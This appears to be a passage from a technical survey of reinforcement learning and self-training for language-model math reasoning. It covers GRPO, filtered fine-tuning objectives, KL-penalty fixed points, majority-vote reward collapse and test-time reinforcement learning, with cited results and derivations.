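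The models were the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of Llama-2. Some runs started from models already trained on human-written solutions to GSM8K, and others started from the pretrained models with two worked examples in the prompt.

| GSM8K test accuracy | Start, greedy | Start, vote over 96 | Start, any of 96 correct | Expert iteration, greedy | PPO, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, human solutions first | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
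| 13B, human solutions first | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 7B, pretrained only | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 13B, pretrained only | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

In the first two rows, one greedy answer after expert iteration is almost exactly as accurate as a 96-sample vote from the starting model. Training on checked answers could have beaten the vote, since at least one of the 96 samples was correct on 72% and 84% of the test questions, but accuracy stopped improving near the vote's level. The trained model and the vote may still have gotten different questions right.

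In the lower two rows, by contrast, a single answer from the trained model is correct more often than the prompted model produces even one correct answer in 96 samples. Pretrained Llama-2 was probably failing at things every question requires, such as working step by step and finishing with an answer, and training on some questions fixed these failures on all of them.

PPO is more complex than expert iteration but had no clear advantage over it. In the runs that started from models trained on human solutions, PPO peaked after about 60,000 samples and expert iteration used roughly ten times as many, but both took about a day. In the runs from pretrained models, cutting expert iteration to four samples per question made it about as sample-efficient as PPO on GSM8K but lowered its accuracy by a few points. Havrilla and colleagues conclude that neither method explored much beyond solutions the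 models could already produce.

### GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to do without PPO's second network, which is usually about as large as the policy. The group average serves as the baseline instead, and GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. If the rewards in a group have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the *advantage* of a response with reward $r$ is

$$A = \frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}$$

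and every token in the response gets that advantage. Two restraints keep the policy from moving too fast. Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability beyond a set ratio of its value at sampling time, and a KL penalty discourages drift from a reference model.

In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO with 64 responses per question raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. The rewards in that run came from a trained reward model. With gold rewards, the advantages take a simpler form. If a share $p$ of the group is correct, each correct response gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong one gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, so the rarer outcome gets the larger weight. On Problem B from the first section, which the model solves with probability 0.30, these are about +1.53 and −0.65. At $p = 0.90$ they would be +0.33 and −3.

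### What filtering climbs and what reinforcement learning climbs

GRPO looks quite unlike fine-tuning on filtered samples, but the two are closely related. Take one prompt, and let $\nabla$ stand for the gradient, the direction in which a change to the weights raises a quantity fastest. Because $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$,

$$\nabla p \;=\; \sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\nabla\pi(y) \;=\; \sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y) \;=\; p\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y)\,\big|\,y\ \text{correct}\big]$$

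The left-hand side is the direction that basic reinforcement learning (REINFORCE) follows to maximize expected reward. The expectation on the right is the average update that supervised fine-tuning makes on correct samples. So for a single problem, the two methods change the weights in the same direction and differ only in the size of the change.

With many problems, the sizes matter. Dividing both sides by $p$ gives

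$$\nabla\log p \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y)\,\big|\,y\ \text{correct}\big]$$

So filtered fine-tuning that gives every problem equal weight maximizes the average of $\log p$, while reinforcement learning maximizes the average of $p$. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) places GRPO between the two, because dividing by the standard deviation makes it maximize approximately the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. The table shows how much weight each method gives to the average update on correct samples, for one problem the model often solves and one it rarely solves.

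| Method | Climbs | Weight at p = 0.40 | Weight at p = 0.04 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | $p$ | 0.40 | 0.04 | 10 |
| GRPO | $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | 0.82 | 0.20 | 4 |
| Filtered fine-tuning, equal weight per problem | $\log p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each problem must have equal weight. If every accepted *response* counts equally, a problem with ten times as many correct samples gets ten times the weight, and the method follows the gradient of $p$ again. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) warns of this bias towards easy prompts in methods that draw the same number of samples for every prompt. ReST-EM's limit of ten solutions per problem is a compromise between the two weightings. With 32 samples, problems that the model solves more than about 31% of the time tend to reach the limit and count equally, while harder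 ones still count roughly in proportion to $p$.

The $\log p$ result also assumes that at least one sample is correct. With $N$ samples, this happens with probability $1-(1-p)^N$, and *ANCORA* (2026) notes that this probability multiplies the average update. With 16 samples, it is nearly 1 at $p=0.40$ but only 0.48 at $p=0.04$. When $p$ is much smaller, it is close to $Np$, so filtered fine-tuning loses its extra emphasis on the hardest problems.

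*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows what the method climbs with a finite number of samples:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{k}\,\text{pass@}k$$

With $N=1$, this is ordinary reinforcement learning, and as $N$ grows, its gradient approaches that of $\log p$. Extra samples usually only reduce the noise in an estimate, but here they also change the objective.

Researchers disagree somewhat about whether the choice of objective matters. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any of these objectives over plain $p$, since all of them are highest when every problem has a success rate of 1. They compare choosing between GRPO and REINFORCE to choosing between two standard loss functions for classifiers. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports that its $\log p$ method beat GRPO on every model and task it tried, and was up to 20 times more efficient when sampling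 with a perfect checker after training. Both positions can be right, because a model that could solve everything would reach a success rate of 1 on every problem under any of these objectives, but a real model has limited capacity and training time, and the weights affect which problems improve first.

### Wrong samples and fresh samples

Filtered fine-tuning ignores wrong responses, while GRPO lowers their probability by subtracting the group's average reward. In expectation, this subtraction hardly changes the direction of the update. Probabilities must sum to one, so making correct responses more likely already makes wrong ones less likely.

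Negative advantages help mostly by reducing noise. If all 16 responses in a group are correct, filtered fine-tuning still pushes the model towards those 16 texts, at the expense of other correct solutions it happened not to sample. GRPO gives every response an advantage of zero, so the group doesn't change the model. If 15 of the 16 are correct, the wrong one gets an advantage of about −3.9 and each correct one about +0.26, so training concentrates on the mistake.

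The experiments don't settle how much negative advantages help. In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO beat filtered fine-tuning on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. But GRPO used graded scores from a reward model, while filtering used only whether an answer was correct, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of negative advantages. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that training on correct samples alone was competitive with GRPO. It attributed GRPO's main benefit to discarding prompts on which every response is wrong, and found that normalizing rewards contributed little.

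The evidence for using fresh samples is clearer. *DeepSeekMath* compared filtered fine-tuning on samples from the initial model with the same method on samples from the model as it trained. The two performed similarly early on, but the version with fresh samples later did much better. The derivation above suggests why, since its expectation is over the current policy's correct responses, and samples from an old policy match that distribution less and less well as training continues. A better model also solves some problems that the initial one missed, which adds them to the training data.

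### How small selections compound

A single update may change a success rate only slightly, but each update starts from the result of the last. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) train a model to imitate the best of $N$ of its own responses. They note that choosing the best of $N$ from a model that already gives the best of $N$ is the same as choosing the best of $N^2$ from the original.

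With a reward of 0 or 1, one round of perfect imitation raises the success probability from $p$ to pass@$N$:

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

On Problem B with $N=2$, the probability rises from 0.30 to 0.51, 0.76 and then 0.94. The last figure equals the base model's pass@8 in the first section's table, because three rounds of best-of-two are equivalent to one best-of-eight. Six rounds are equivalent to one best-of-64, so repeated small selections can match a search that would take a lot of compute to run all at once. For any $p$ above zero, the probability approaches 1 as the rounds continue.

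Best-of-two improves the model more gradually than filtering does. When both samples are wrong, it still returns one of them and the model learns to imitate it, whereas perfect imitation of only the correct samples would raise the success probability to 1 in a single round. Real training runs take small steps, so the gradual version describes them better. Sessa and colleagues also prefer a small $N$ because their rewards come from a learned model of human preferences, and sampling with a very large $N$ tends to find responses that exploit that model's errors.

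### The KL penalty and GRPO's fixed point

A KL penalty puts a limit on this climb. Suppose that training maximizes expected reward minus $b$ times the KL divergence from a reference policy. The best possible policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r/b}$ and then rescales. Correct responses gain a factor of $e^{1/b}$ over wrong ones, so

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} \;=\; e^{1/b}\,\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}$$

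With $b=0.5$, the odds of success rise by a factor of 7.4. This raises the probability of success on Problem B from 0.30 to 0.76, about the same as two rounds of best-of-two. The relative probabilities of correct responses don't change, so if one correct derivation was twice as probable as another before training, it still is afterwards.

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, extends this to GRPO. There the gap in advantage between a correct and a wrong response is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and it takes the place of the reward's gap of 1. It changes as $p$ does, so the result is a sequence:

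$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} \;=\; \frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{b\,\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})+\varepsilon}}\right)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For Problem B with $b=2$, the success rate goes from 0.30 to 0.56, drops back to 0.54 and stays there. With $b=1$ it goes to 0.79, 0.83 and 0.86, and passes 0.99 in the ninth round. The standard deviation of a 0/1 reward is never more than one half, so GRPO amplifies success at least as much as the plain penalized objective would with half the penalty.

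Mroueh proves that if $p_{\text{ref}}$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, every fixed point of this sequence is higher than $p_{\text{ref}}$. The proof that the sequence converges to a fixed point requires a large enough penalty and a starting point close enough to that fixed point. For some settings, the success rate fluctuates instead of converging.

The result describes an idealized GRPO that leaves out clipping, uses the true success rate instead of an estimate from a group, and keeps the reference policy fixed. It also assumes that each round finds the best of all possible policies, as if the model could adjust every response to every prompt separately. Some versions of GRPO have no KL penalty. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), for example, drops it to encourage exploration.

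Mroueh also ran GRPO on GSM8K with a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and $b=0.1$. With a penalty this weak, the formula multiplies the odds of success by at least $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million, so any problem the model solved even once in 50 tries should end up with a success rate of almost 1. After one pass through the training data, the average on test problems rose only from 21% to 37.5%. The theory correctly predicted an increase, but its size depended on how much the model could learn in one pass and apply to new problems, which the formula doesn't account for.

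### Why zero stays at zero, and what shared weights change

None of these methods helps with problem C, which the base model never solves. If $p=0$, then $1-(1-p)^N$ is 0 for every $N$. The odds of success are also 0, and they stay 0 when multiplied by $e^{1/b}$. Davis and Recht conclude that if neither the base model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer, no refinement of the algorithm will make progress. In STaR, the engineer helps by providing hints.

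Because the formulas use exact probabilities, they would raise even a success rate of one in a billion, given enough rounds. A real training run draws a finite number of samples, and at that rate they would almost certainly include no answer that passes the check.

All these calculations treat each problem separately, and shared weights break that assumption. Suppose the model takes a small step of size $\eta$ along $\nabla\log p_A$, to make correct answers to Problem A more likely. To first order, the effect on Problem C is

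$$\Delta\log p_C \;\approx\; \eta\;\nabla\log p_C\cdot\nabla\log p_A$$

Treating each problem separately assumes this product is zero. If it is positive because the two problems draw on some of the same skills, each step on A multiplies $p_C$ by a factor slightly above 1. Many such steps can raise $p_C$ from far too low for sampling to find correct answers to a level where they start to appear, and the model can then train on those answers too. If the product is negative, progress on A lowers $p_C$.

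In STaR's arithmetic experiments, GPT-J with worked examples in the prompt got less than 1% of two-digit additions right and almost none of the longer ones. When Zelikman and colleagues trained it without hints, it learned in stages, and usually did poorly on sums of one length until it was good at sums one digit shorter. Getting good at one length made correct answers at the next likely enough to appear in its samples. With hints, it learned several lengths at once. In one such run it went on to solve many nine- and ten-digit sums, although it had never trained on any.

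The models in this section did not train on the test problems, so their test scores are all evidence of transfer too. The most striking example is Havrilla and colleagues' pretrained models.

But transfer requires some initial successes, and it doesn't extend to every problem. Zelikman and colleagues could not start the loop with GPT-2, an older and weaker model, even on arithmetic. In Mroueh's run, most of the test problems that the model had never solved before training stayed unsolved.

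## Training on majority answers: early gains, a limit and collapse

The methods in the previous section all need correct answers to check against. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) replaced that check with a majority vote, so they could train on questions without known answers. They gave PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, a few worked examples and sampled 32 solutions to each training question. They then kept every solution that reached the most common final answer and fine-tuned the model on those solutions. They ran this loop only once.

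Some majority answers were wrong, and the procedure gives these less weight but does not remove them. Larger majorities were more often correct on the GSM8K training questions. The researchers kept every solution that reached the majority answer, so a question with 30 such solutions added 30 training examples, and one with 10 added 10. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) had already suggested using agreement to estimate a model's confidence.

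| Accuracy (%) | One answer, before | Vote, before | One answer, after | Vote, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 56.5 | 74.4 | 73.5 | 82.1 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 70.6 | 78.2 | 76.2 | 83.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 85.2 | 88.7 | 88.3 | 89.8 |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 86.4 | 90.0 | 93.0 | 94.4 |
| ANLI-A2 (does a text support a claim?) | 58.9 | 64.5 | 65.3 | 66.5 |
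| ANLI-A3 (the same, harder) | 60.6 | 63.4 | 67.3 | 67.9 |

The single answers come from greedy decoding. On the first three benchmarks, one answer from the trained model is slightly less accurate than the original model's vote. On GSM8K, one of these three, training closed 17.0 points of a 17.9-point gap. On the other three benchmarks, one answer from the trained model is 0.8 to 3.9 points more accurate than the vote.

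Higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean better reasoning. When the trained model answered ANLI-A3 questions directly, without writing any reasoning, its accuracy rose from 55.8% to 66.9%, almost as high as with reasoning. Much of that gain may come from getting used to the task and its three fixed options. This explanation seems to fit GSM8K less well, because direct answers there were only 32.2% accurate. A model trained on GSM8K's majority answers without the solutions also scored only 61.6% when it reasoned, against 73.5% for the full method.

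The trained model's distribution was also sharper. A vote over five of its samples beat a vote over 32 of the original model's. The best sampling temperature for voting rose from 0.7 to 1.2, and Huang, Gu and colleagues attribute this increase to the trained model's lower entropy (less spread-out probabilities).

The method helped UL2, a weaker public model, much less. UL2's majority answer was right on only 6.4% of GSM8K questions, and training raised its single-answer accuracy from 5.4% to 6.1%. Huang, Gu and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to the model's size. A more direct explanation for GSM8K is that nearly all the answers it trained on must have been wrong.

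### The vote as a reward

Huang, Gu and colleagues took their votes from the starting model and never updated them. If training improves the model, its votes should improve too, and those votes could then improve the model further. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used updated votes in a reinforcement learning loop called Self-Rewarded Training. At every step, the current model writes a group of responses to each prompt, and those that agree with the group's most common answer get a majority-vote reward of 1. Training otherwise works as it does with gold rewards. The update rule was RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses in its group.

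Shafayat and colleagues trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on each of three datasets, with 16 prompts per step and 32 samples per prompt. They measured pass@1 on three separate sets of competition problems. When they trained on the MATH dataset or on old American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) problems, the majority-vote reward did about as well as the gold reward. With either training set, accuracy peaked at roughly twice the starting model's.

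The third training set was DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 competition problems. Accuracy again rose about as fast at first as with gold rewards, and roughly doubled. It peaked at about 75% of the accuracy that gold-reward training eventually reached. The peak came after 400 to 600 steps, when the model had seen not much more than half of the problems. Accuracy then collapsed, and by step 1,200 the model answered every question with some unrelated words followed by the number 1. Training on MATH for more than two passes through the data also ended in collapse.

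A vote can't correct a wrong majority, as the first section explained, but that limit doesn't seem to be the only problem here. On its own, it would leave the model about as accurate as its own vote, and the collapsed model was far worse.

### What happens on a single prompt

The limit is easiest to derive for a single prompt, assuming no other training affects the model's answers to it. Let $m$ be the model's most likely answer, and suppose the vote uses enough samples to return $m$.

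Take the penalized update from the previous section, with penalty weight $b$, but measure the penalty from the current policy at each round. The update multiplies the probability of every response ending in $m$ by $e^{1/b}$ and then rescales all the probabilities. After $n$ rounds,

$$\frac{p_n(m)}{1-p_n(m)} \;=\; e^{n/b}\,\frac{p_0(m)}{1-p_0(m)}$$

This holds only if $m$ wins every vote. It does, because the probabilities of all the other answers shrink by the same factor, so none of them can overtake $m$. The odds of $m$ grow without bound, so its probability approaches 1.

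On Problem B from the first section, the mode is a wrong answer. With $b=1$, the probabilities change as follows:

| Round | Favoured wrong answer | Correct answer | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.004 | 0.003 |

With gold rewards, the same five rounds would raise the probability of the correct answer from 0.30 to 0.98. The damage is also hard to undo, because if a checker were introduced after round 5, only about one in eight groups of 32 samples would contain a correct response for it to reward.

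Real votes use few samples, so the most likely answer sometimes loses. On Problem B, the correct answer would win the first vote about 10% of the time with 32 samples and about 26% with eight. Real updates are also much smaller than the ones in the table, so one lucky vote barely changes the probabilities.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, published in March 2026, states the general result as a theorem. If the majority answer never changes during training and its probability rises at every step, that probability converges to 1, with the gap to 1 shrinking by a roughly constant factor per step. In the limit, the policy is the starting policy restricted to responses that end in the original majority answer, with their relative probabilities unchanged.

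The second assumption isn't enough, since a probability can rise at every step and still level off at 0.8. The proof in the appendix therefore also assumes that each update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to the best policy for that round. If every update covered the whole distance, the error would eventually be multiplied by $e^{-1/b}$ at each step, as in the table.

The proof also uses a penalty measured from the current policy. A penalty measured from a fixed reference policy would limit the total increase in the majority answer's odds to a factor of $e^{1/b}$, but Shafayat and colleagues used a weight of $b = 0.001$, which makes that factor $e^{1000}$.

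The researchers checked the theorem by training on four MATH-500 problems one at a time, with 1,024 samples per vote. On each problem, the majority answer started with between 7% and 15% of the samples, never changed, and had at least 98.5% after 50 steps. An answer can therefore take over from a small initial share, as long as every other answer has a smaller one.

They also trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, using a related reward based on the likelihood the model assigns to its own response. On 22 of them, training didn't change whether the greedy answer was correct. Two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The two improvements are consistent with the theorem because the greedy answer can differ from the response that gets the highest reward, and on those two problems the highest-reward response was usually correct from early on.

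### Rise and fall on large datasets

The same study compared majority-vote and gold rewards on a small general model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using the DAPO problems. For a while, the majority-vote run matched or beat the gold run on three benchmarks. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. Its *reward accuracy*, which is how often the majority-vote reward agreed with the gold reward, also fell.

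They varied the sampling temperature, the number of samples, the size of each update batch and the KL penalty. Some of these strongly affected when the decline began, but it occurred under nearly every setting. A run that combined the most stable choices still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Four rewards based on the model's own confidence also failed, some leading to very short responses and others to repetitive ones.

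*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* explains the fall by the same mechanism as the theorem. Training amplifies whatever the model already prefers, which helps when its confident answers tend to be correct and hurts when they don't. This explains why some answers become confidently wrong, but it can't explain the whole fall. If the majority answer to every problem stayed the same, accuracy on the training problems would rise to the starting model's maj@k and stay there. For accuracy to fall to nearly zero, majority answers that were originally right must become wrong. The theorem's first assumption must therefore fail in these runs, because of how training on one prompt affects the answers to others.

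### One answer for every question

The majority-vote reward is highest when all the responses to a prompt agree, so, as Shafayat and colleagues point out, it encourages agreement whether or not the answers are correct. A model that always gives the correct answer earns full reward, but so does a model that gives the same wrong answer to a prompt every time, or one that answers 1 to every prompt.

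Among these equally rewarded policies, answering 1 to everything is by far the simplest because it doesn't require reading the question. Solving thousands of competition problems consistently is much harder, and so is memorizing a separate answer to each.

The model can reach this policy gradually. Suppose the correct answer to Problem A has probability 0.40, and one of the four wrong answers, the number 1, has probability 0.15. On some other hard problems, 1 is already the most common answer, so the reward makes it more likely there. Because all the problems share the same weights, those updates may also make 1 somewhat more likely on A. If they triple its probability relative to the other answers, 1 wins the vote on A. From then on, training on A also makes 1 more likely, both on A and on other problems.

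This sort of feedback would produce a sudden change rather than a slow decline, which is what Shafayat and colleagues saw. The reward jumped as accuracy collapsed, and the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply at the same point.

A model can collapse in this way while still reasoning correctly. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems with majority-vote rewards. The model improved at first and collapsed after about 500 steps. At step 846, one problem asked how much sucrose to add to 100 grams of water to make a solution of a given concentration. The model correctly worked out 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. On a problem about the maximum speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. Both responses earned full reward because the other responses to the same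 problem also ended in 0.

The reward depends only on the final answer, so training did not push the model to change the reasoning before it. This model would score near zero on a benchmark even though it can still solve some of the problems. In Shafayat and colleagues' run, however, the reasoning had also turned into gibberish.

### When training stays stable

If updates from other problems cause the collapse, it should depend on how many other problems there are. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* tested random subsets of DAPO containing 32 to 16,384 problems, with 32 problems per step for 600 steps. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. The paper repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds. The 32-problem runs never collapsed, and the 512-problem runs always did.

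With 32 problems, the model trains on every problem at every step, so its answers to each can quickly converge. Once all the samples for a problem agree, the problem stops contributing to training. Shafayat and colleagues suggest this is why their model stayed stable when they trained it directly on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. (TTRL, the subject of the next section, trains on test questions in the same way.) With 16,384 problems, each comes up only about once in 600 steps, so nearly every change in the model's answer to a given problem comes from updates on other problems.

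*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* gives a similar explanation, that small datasets cause local overfitting instead of a general shift in the policy. Its KL divergence measurements are weaker evidence for this than the runs themselves, because they differ only modestly between the stable run and the collapsed one. After 600 steps, the divergence from the starting model was 0.057 in the stable run with 32 problems and about twice that in the collapsed run with 512.

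Training on small datasets remained stable even when the votes were wrong. The researchers picked 32 problems like B, on which the starting model's 64-sample vote was wrong and the winning answer had more than 40% of the samples. Training used eight-sample votes. At most one or two majority answers were correct in the early steps, and none were after step 100. The model became confidently wrong on the training problems, as the single-prompt result predicts, but its accuracy rose on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, another set of competition problems.

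In a related experiment, the researchers trained on six problems, one at a time, with the likelihood-based reward. The highest-reward response was wrong for most of the six, but two problems outside the training set went from wrong to right. The same two had improved in the 25-problem experiment, so the model already leaned towards correct responses on them, and a general sharpening would have been enough to correct them. The effect also depends on how the updates for different problems combine, which a later section covers.

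The *Model Collapse Step* is the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Across seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, those that collapsed later gained more from ordinary training with gold rewards. The collapse step predicted these gains better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 did, and measuring it took 5.6 times fewer tokens than the gold-reward training.

With the fastest settings, three of the seven models collapsed between steps 14 and 22, and the other four between steps 112 and 195, so much of the correlation could come from the difference between these two groups. Measuring the collapse step as defined requires correct answers, because reward accuracy is a comparison with gold rewards. The study lists the measure as needing none, which is true only of the training.

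### Testing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy collapses. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, as a validation set with correct answers. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all their test sets, so the validation set identified a good stopping point for the others. Stopping there preserves the early gains and requires only a few labels, but it doesn't close the remaining gap to gold-reward training, which was still improving at that point.

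Training on easier problems worked better. Shafayat and colleagues kept the third of DAPO on which the starting model's samples agreed most, which they could identify without knowing the correct answers. The model trained on these problems for three passes without collapsing and did about as well as one trained with gold rewards on the full dataset. Its average reward quickly rose to about 0.9, so it had little to gain from giving the same answer to every problem. Qwen3-14B-Base also remained stable on the easy problems, although it had collapsed on the full set. They caution that longer training could still lead to collapse.

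A third option is to take the votes from the starting model and keep them fixed, as Huang, Gu and colleagues did. The policy that earns the most reward then gives the starting model's majority answer to each problem, and answering 1 to everything earns reward only on problems where that answer was 1. Shafayat and colleagues found this much more stable than updating the votes, with similar accuracy, even though updated votes should have become more accurate as the model improved. However, fixed votes limit the model to the starting model's maj@k on the training problems, apart from any transfer.

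Fixed votes don't always prevent collapse, either. In one deliberately extreme run, *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* sampled eight responses to each of 1,024 problems once, then made 1,024 updates using those samples and their original votes. The model's responses came to agree completely, and accuracy on all three benchmarks dropped to zero. The samples were also out of date, so the run doesn't show that the fixed votes caused the collapse.

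In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to make it harder for a model to reach agreement without solving the problem. In one version, the model answers each question and a rephrased copy of it, and the majority answer to each serves as the label for the other. In another, the votes come from a teacher, a slowly updated average of the model's earlier weights. A third version combines the two. The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B-Base, trained on MATH.

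| Accuracy (%) | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.4 | 27.8 | 20.9 | 3.8 |
| Gold rewards | 82.6 | 87.3 | 54.2 | 17.2 |
| Majority-vote rewards | 79.8 | 89.8 | 49.1 | 15.8 |
| Rephrased questions | 81.2 | 93.7 | 51.2 | 15.1 |
| Slow teacher | 80.8 | 92.4 | 53.5 | 14.5 |
| Both | 81.4 | 91.0 | 54.1 | 13.3 |

All three versions score higher than plain majority voting on the first three benchmarks but lower on AIME 2024. Some of the differences are small. Rephrasing adds 1.4 points on MATH-500, which is seven of the 500 problems. Rephrasing and gold rewards both average 60.3% over the four benchmarks, but only because rephrasing does better on GSM8K, while gold rewards do better on each of the other three. The starting model scored far lower on GSM8K than on the harder MATH-500, so much of the improvement on GSM8K probably comes from fixing something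 basic, such as the answer format.

The majority-vote model in this table clearly hadn't collapsed, so these scores don't measure protection against collapse. Zhang and colleagues' evidence for that protection is their training curves, in which Co-rewarding stayed stable while other methods declined. Co-rewarding makes it harder for a model to reach the policy of answering 1 to everything, but that policy would still earn full reward. The answers to a question and its rephrased copy would match, and a slow teacher would eventually learn to give the same answer. Rephrasing can correct a wrong majority only if the error depends on the wording. If the model most often gives the same wrong answer to Problem B however the question is worded, both labels will be wrong.

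The starting model may matter more than any of these changes. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, only the mathematics-specialized Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B kept its gains under majority-vote rewards, while the general Qwen and Llama models failed. Majority-vote training substantially improved a Llama model with 3 billion parameters after the researchers trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and fine-tuned it on worked reasoning for 43,500 problems. Fine-tuning on the final solutions without the reasoning didn't have this effect. But the researchers had kept only reasoning that ended in a correct answer, so this remedy needs a checker before the label-free training begins.

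## TTRL: single answers that beat the vote they were trained on

In the previous section, majority-vote training was most stable on a few dozen problems that the model saw repeatedly. A benchmark's test questions are often such a set, and training on them with votes needs no answer key. In *TTRL* (short for test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained language models on the same questions used to test them. They report that the trained model's single answers were more accurate than the starting model's majority vote, which could not happen if the model learned each question alone.

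### The design and the scores

At each step, the model generates 64 responses to a question, and their most common answer becomes the label. GRPO then trains the model on 32 of the responses, rewarding those that match the label. The other 32 only make the vote more accurate, and leaving them out of training reduces the gradient computation. The updated model generates the responses for the next vote. Each benchmark has its own training run, which starts from the original model.

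Zuo and colleagues measured pass@1 by averaging over 16 responses per question. Most models had to finish each response within 3,072 tokens in both training and testing. GPQA-Diamond, the last column below, consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

| Pass@1 before → after (%) | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
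| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

On AMC, single answers from the trained 1.5B model were on average over 20 points more accurate than a 16-sample vote from the starting model. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Zuo and colleagues compared the average accuracy of 64 single answers after training with the accuracy of a 64-sample vote before training. The average was higher on every benchmark they checked, by what they call a considerable margin.

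On AIME 2024 the margin seems to have been small. At the start of training, the vote gave the correct label for 37% of the questions (the starting model's maj@64), or about 11 of 30. The trained model's pass@1 was 40.2%, or about 12 of 30. Single answers improved by about 27 points, and roughly 24 of those brought them up to the level of the vote. The two figures also come from different sampling temperatures (1.0 for the vote, 0.6 for the test). PRIME-RL's *TTRL* (2025), the project's code repository, lists three more runs, in which the trained model got 13, 13 and 14 questions right with greedy decoding.

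Zuo and colleagues also trained the 7B model on MATH-500 with gold rewards, which use the test's correct answers. Accuracy under majority-vote rewards followed nearly the same curve. The two rewards differ only on questions where the vote is wrong, and there can't have been many of those by the end, since single answers were 83.4% accurate and voting raised the score further. Gold rewards could in principle bring accuracy on these 500 questions close to 100%, so something other than the labels must have limited the gold run.

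### Where it helps little

TTRL's results were weakest on GPQA-Diamond. The 7B mathematics model lost 1.4 points there, and the 1.5B model started and finished near the 25% that guessing would give, though general models gained a few points. On AIME 2024, the 1.5B model's greedy accuracy stayed at 20.0%, although its sampled accuracy doubled. When Zuo and colleagues trained the same model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, it gained 45 points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest. They conclude that TTRL fails when the model knows too little about the task. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) similarly found, in 30-step runs on several kinds of task, that TTRL helped Qwen a lot in mathematics but gave little or nothing where the model had no relevant prior knowledge.

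TTRL also does badly when a question has several valid answers. In *MS-TTRL*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B puzzles about reconstructing a three-dimensional structure and sampled 27 responses to each. The responses covered 9% of the valid solutions after TTRL, compared with 55% after training with correctness labels and a bonus for rare solutions. The TTRL model was almost always right, but it kept giving the same solution.

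### Better labels and "lucky hits"

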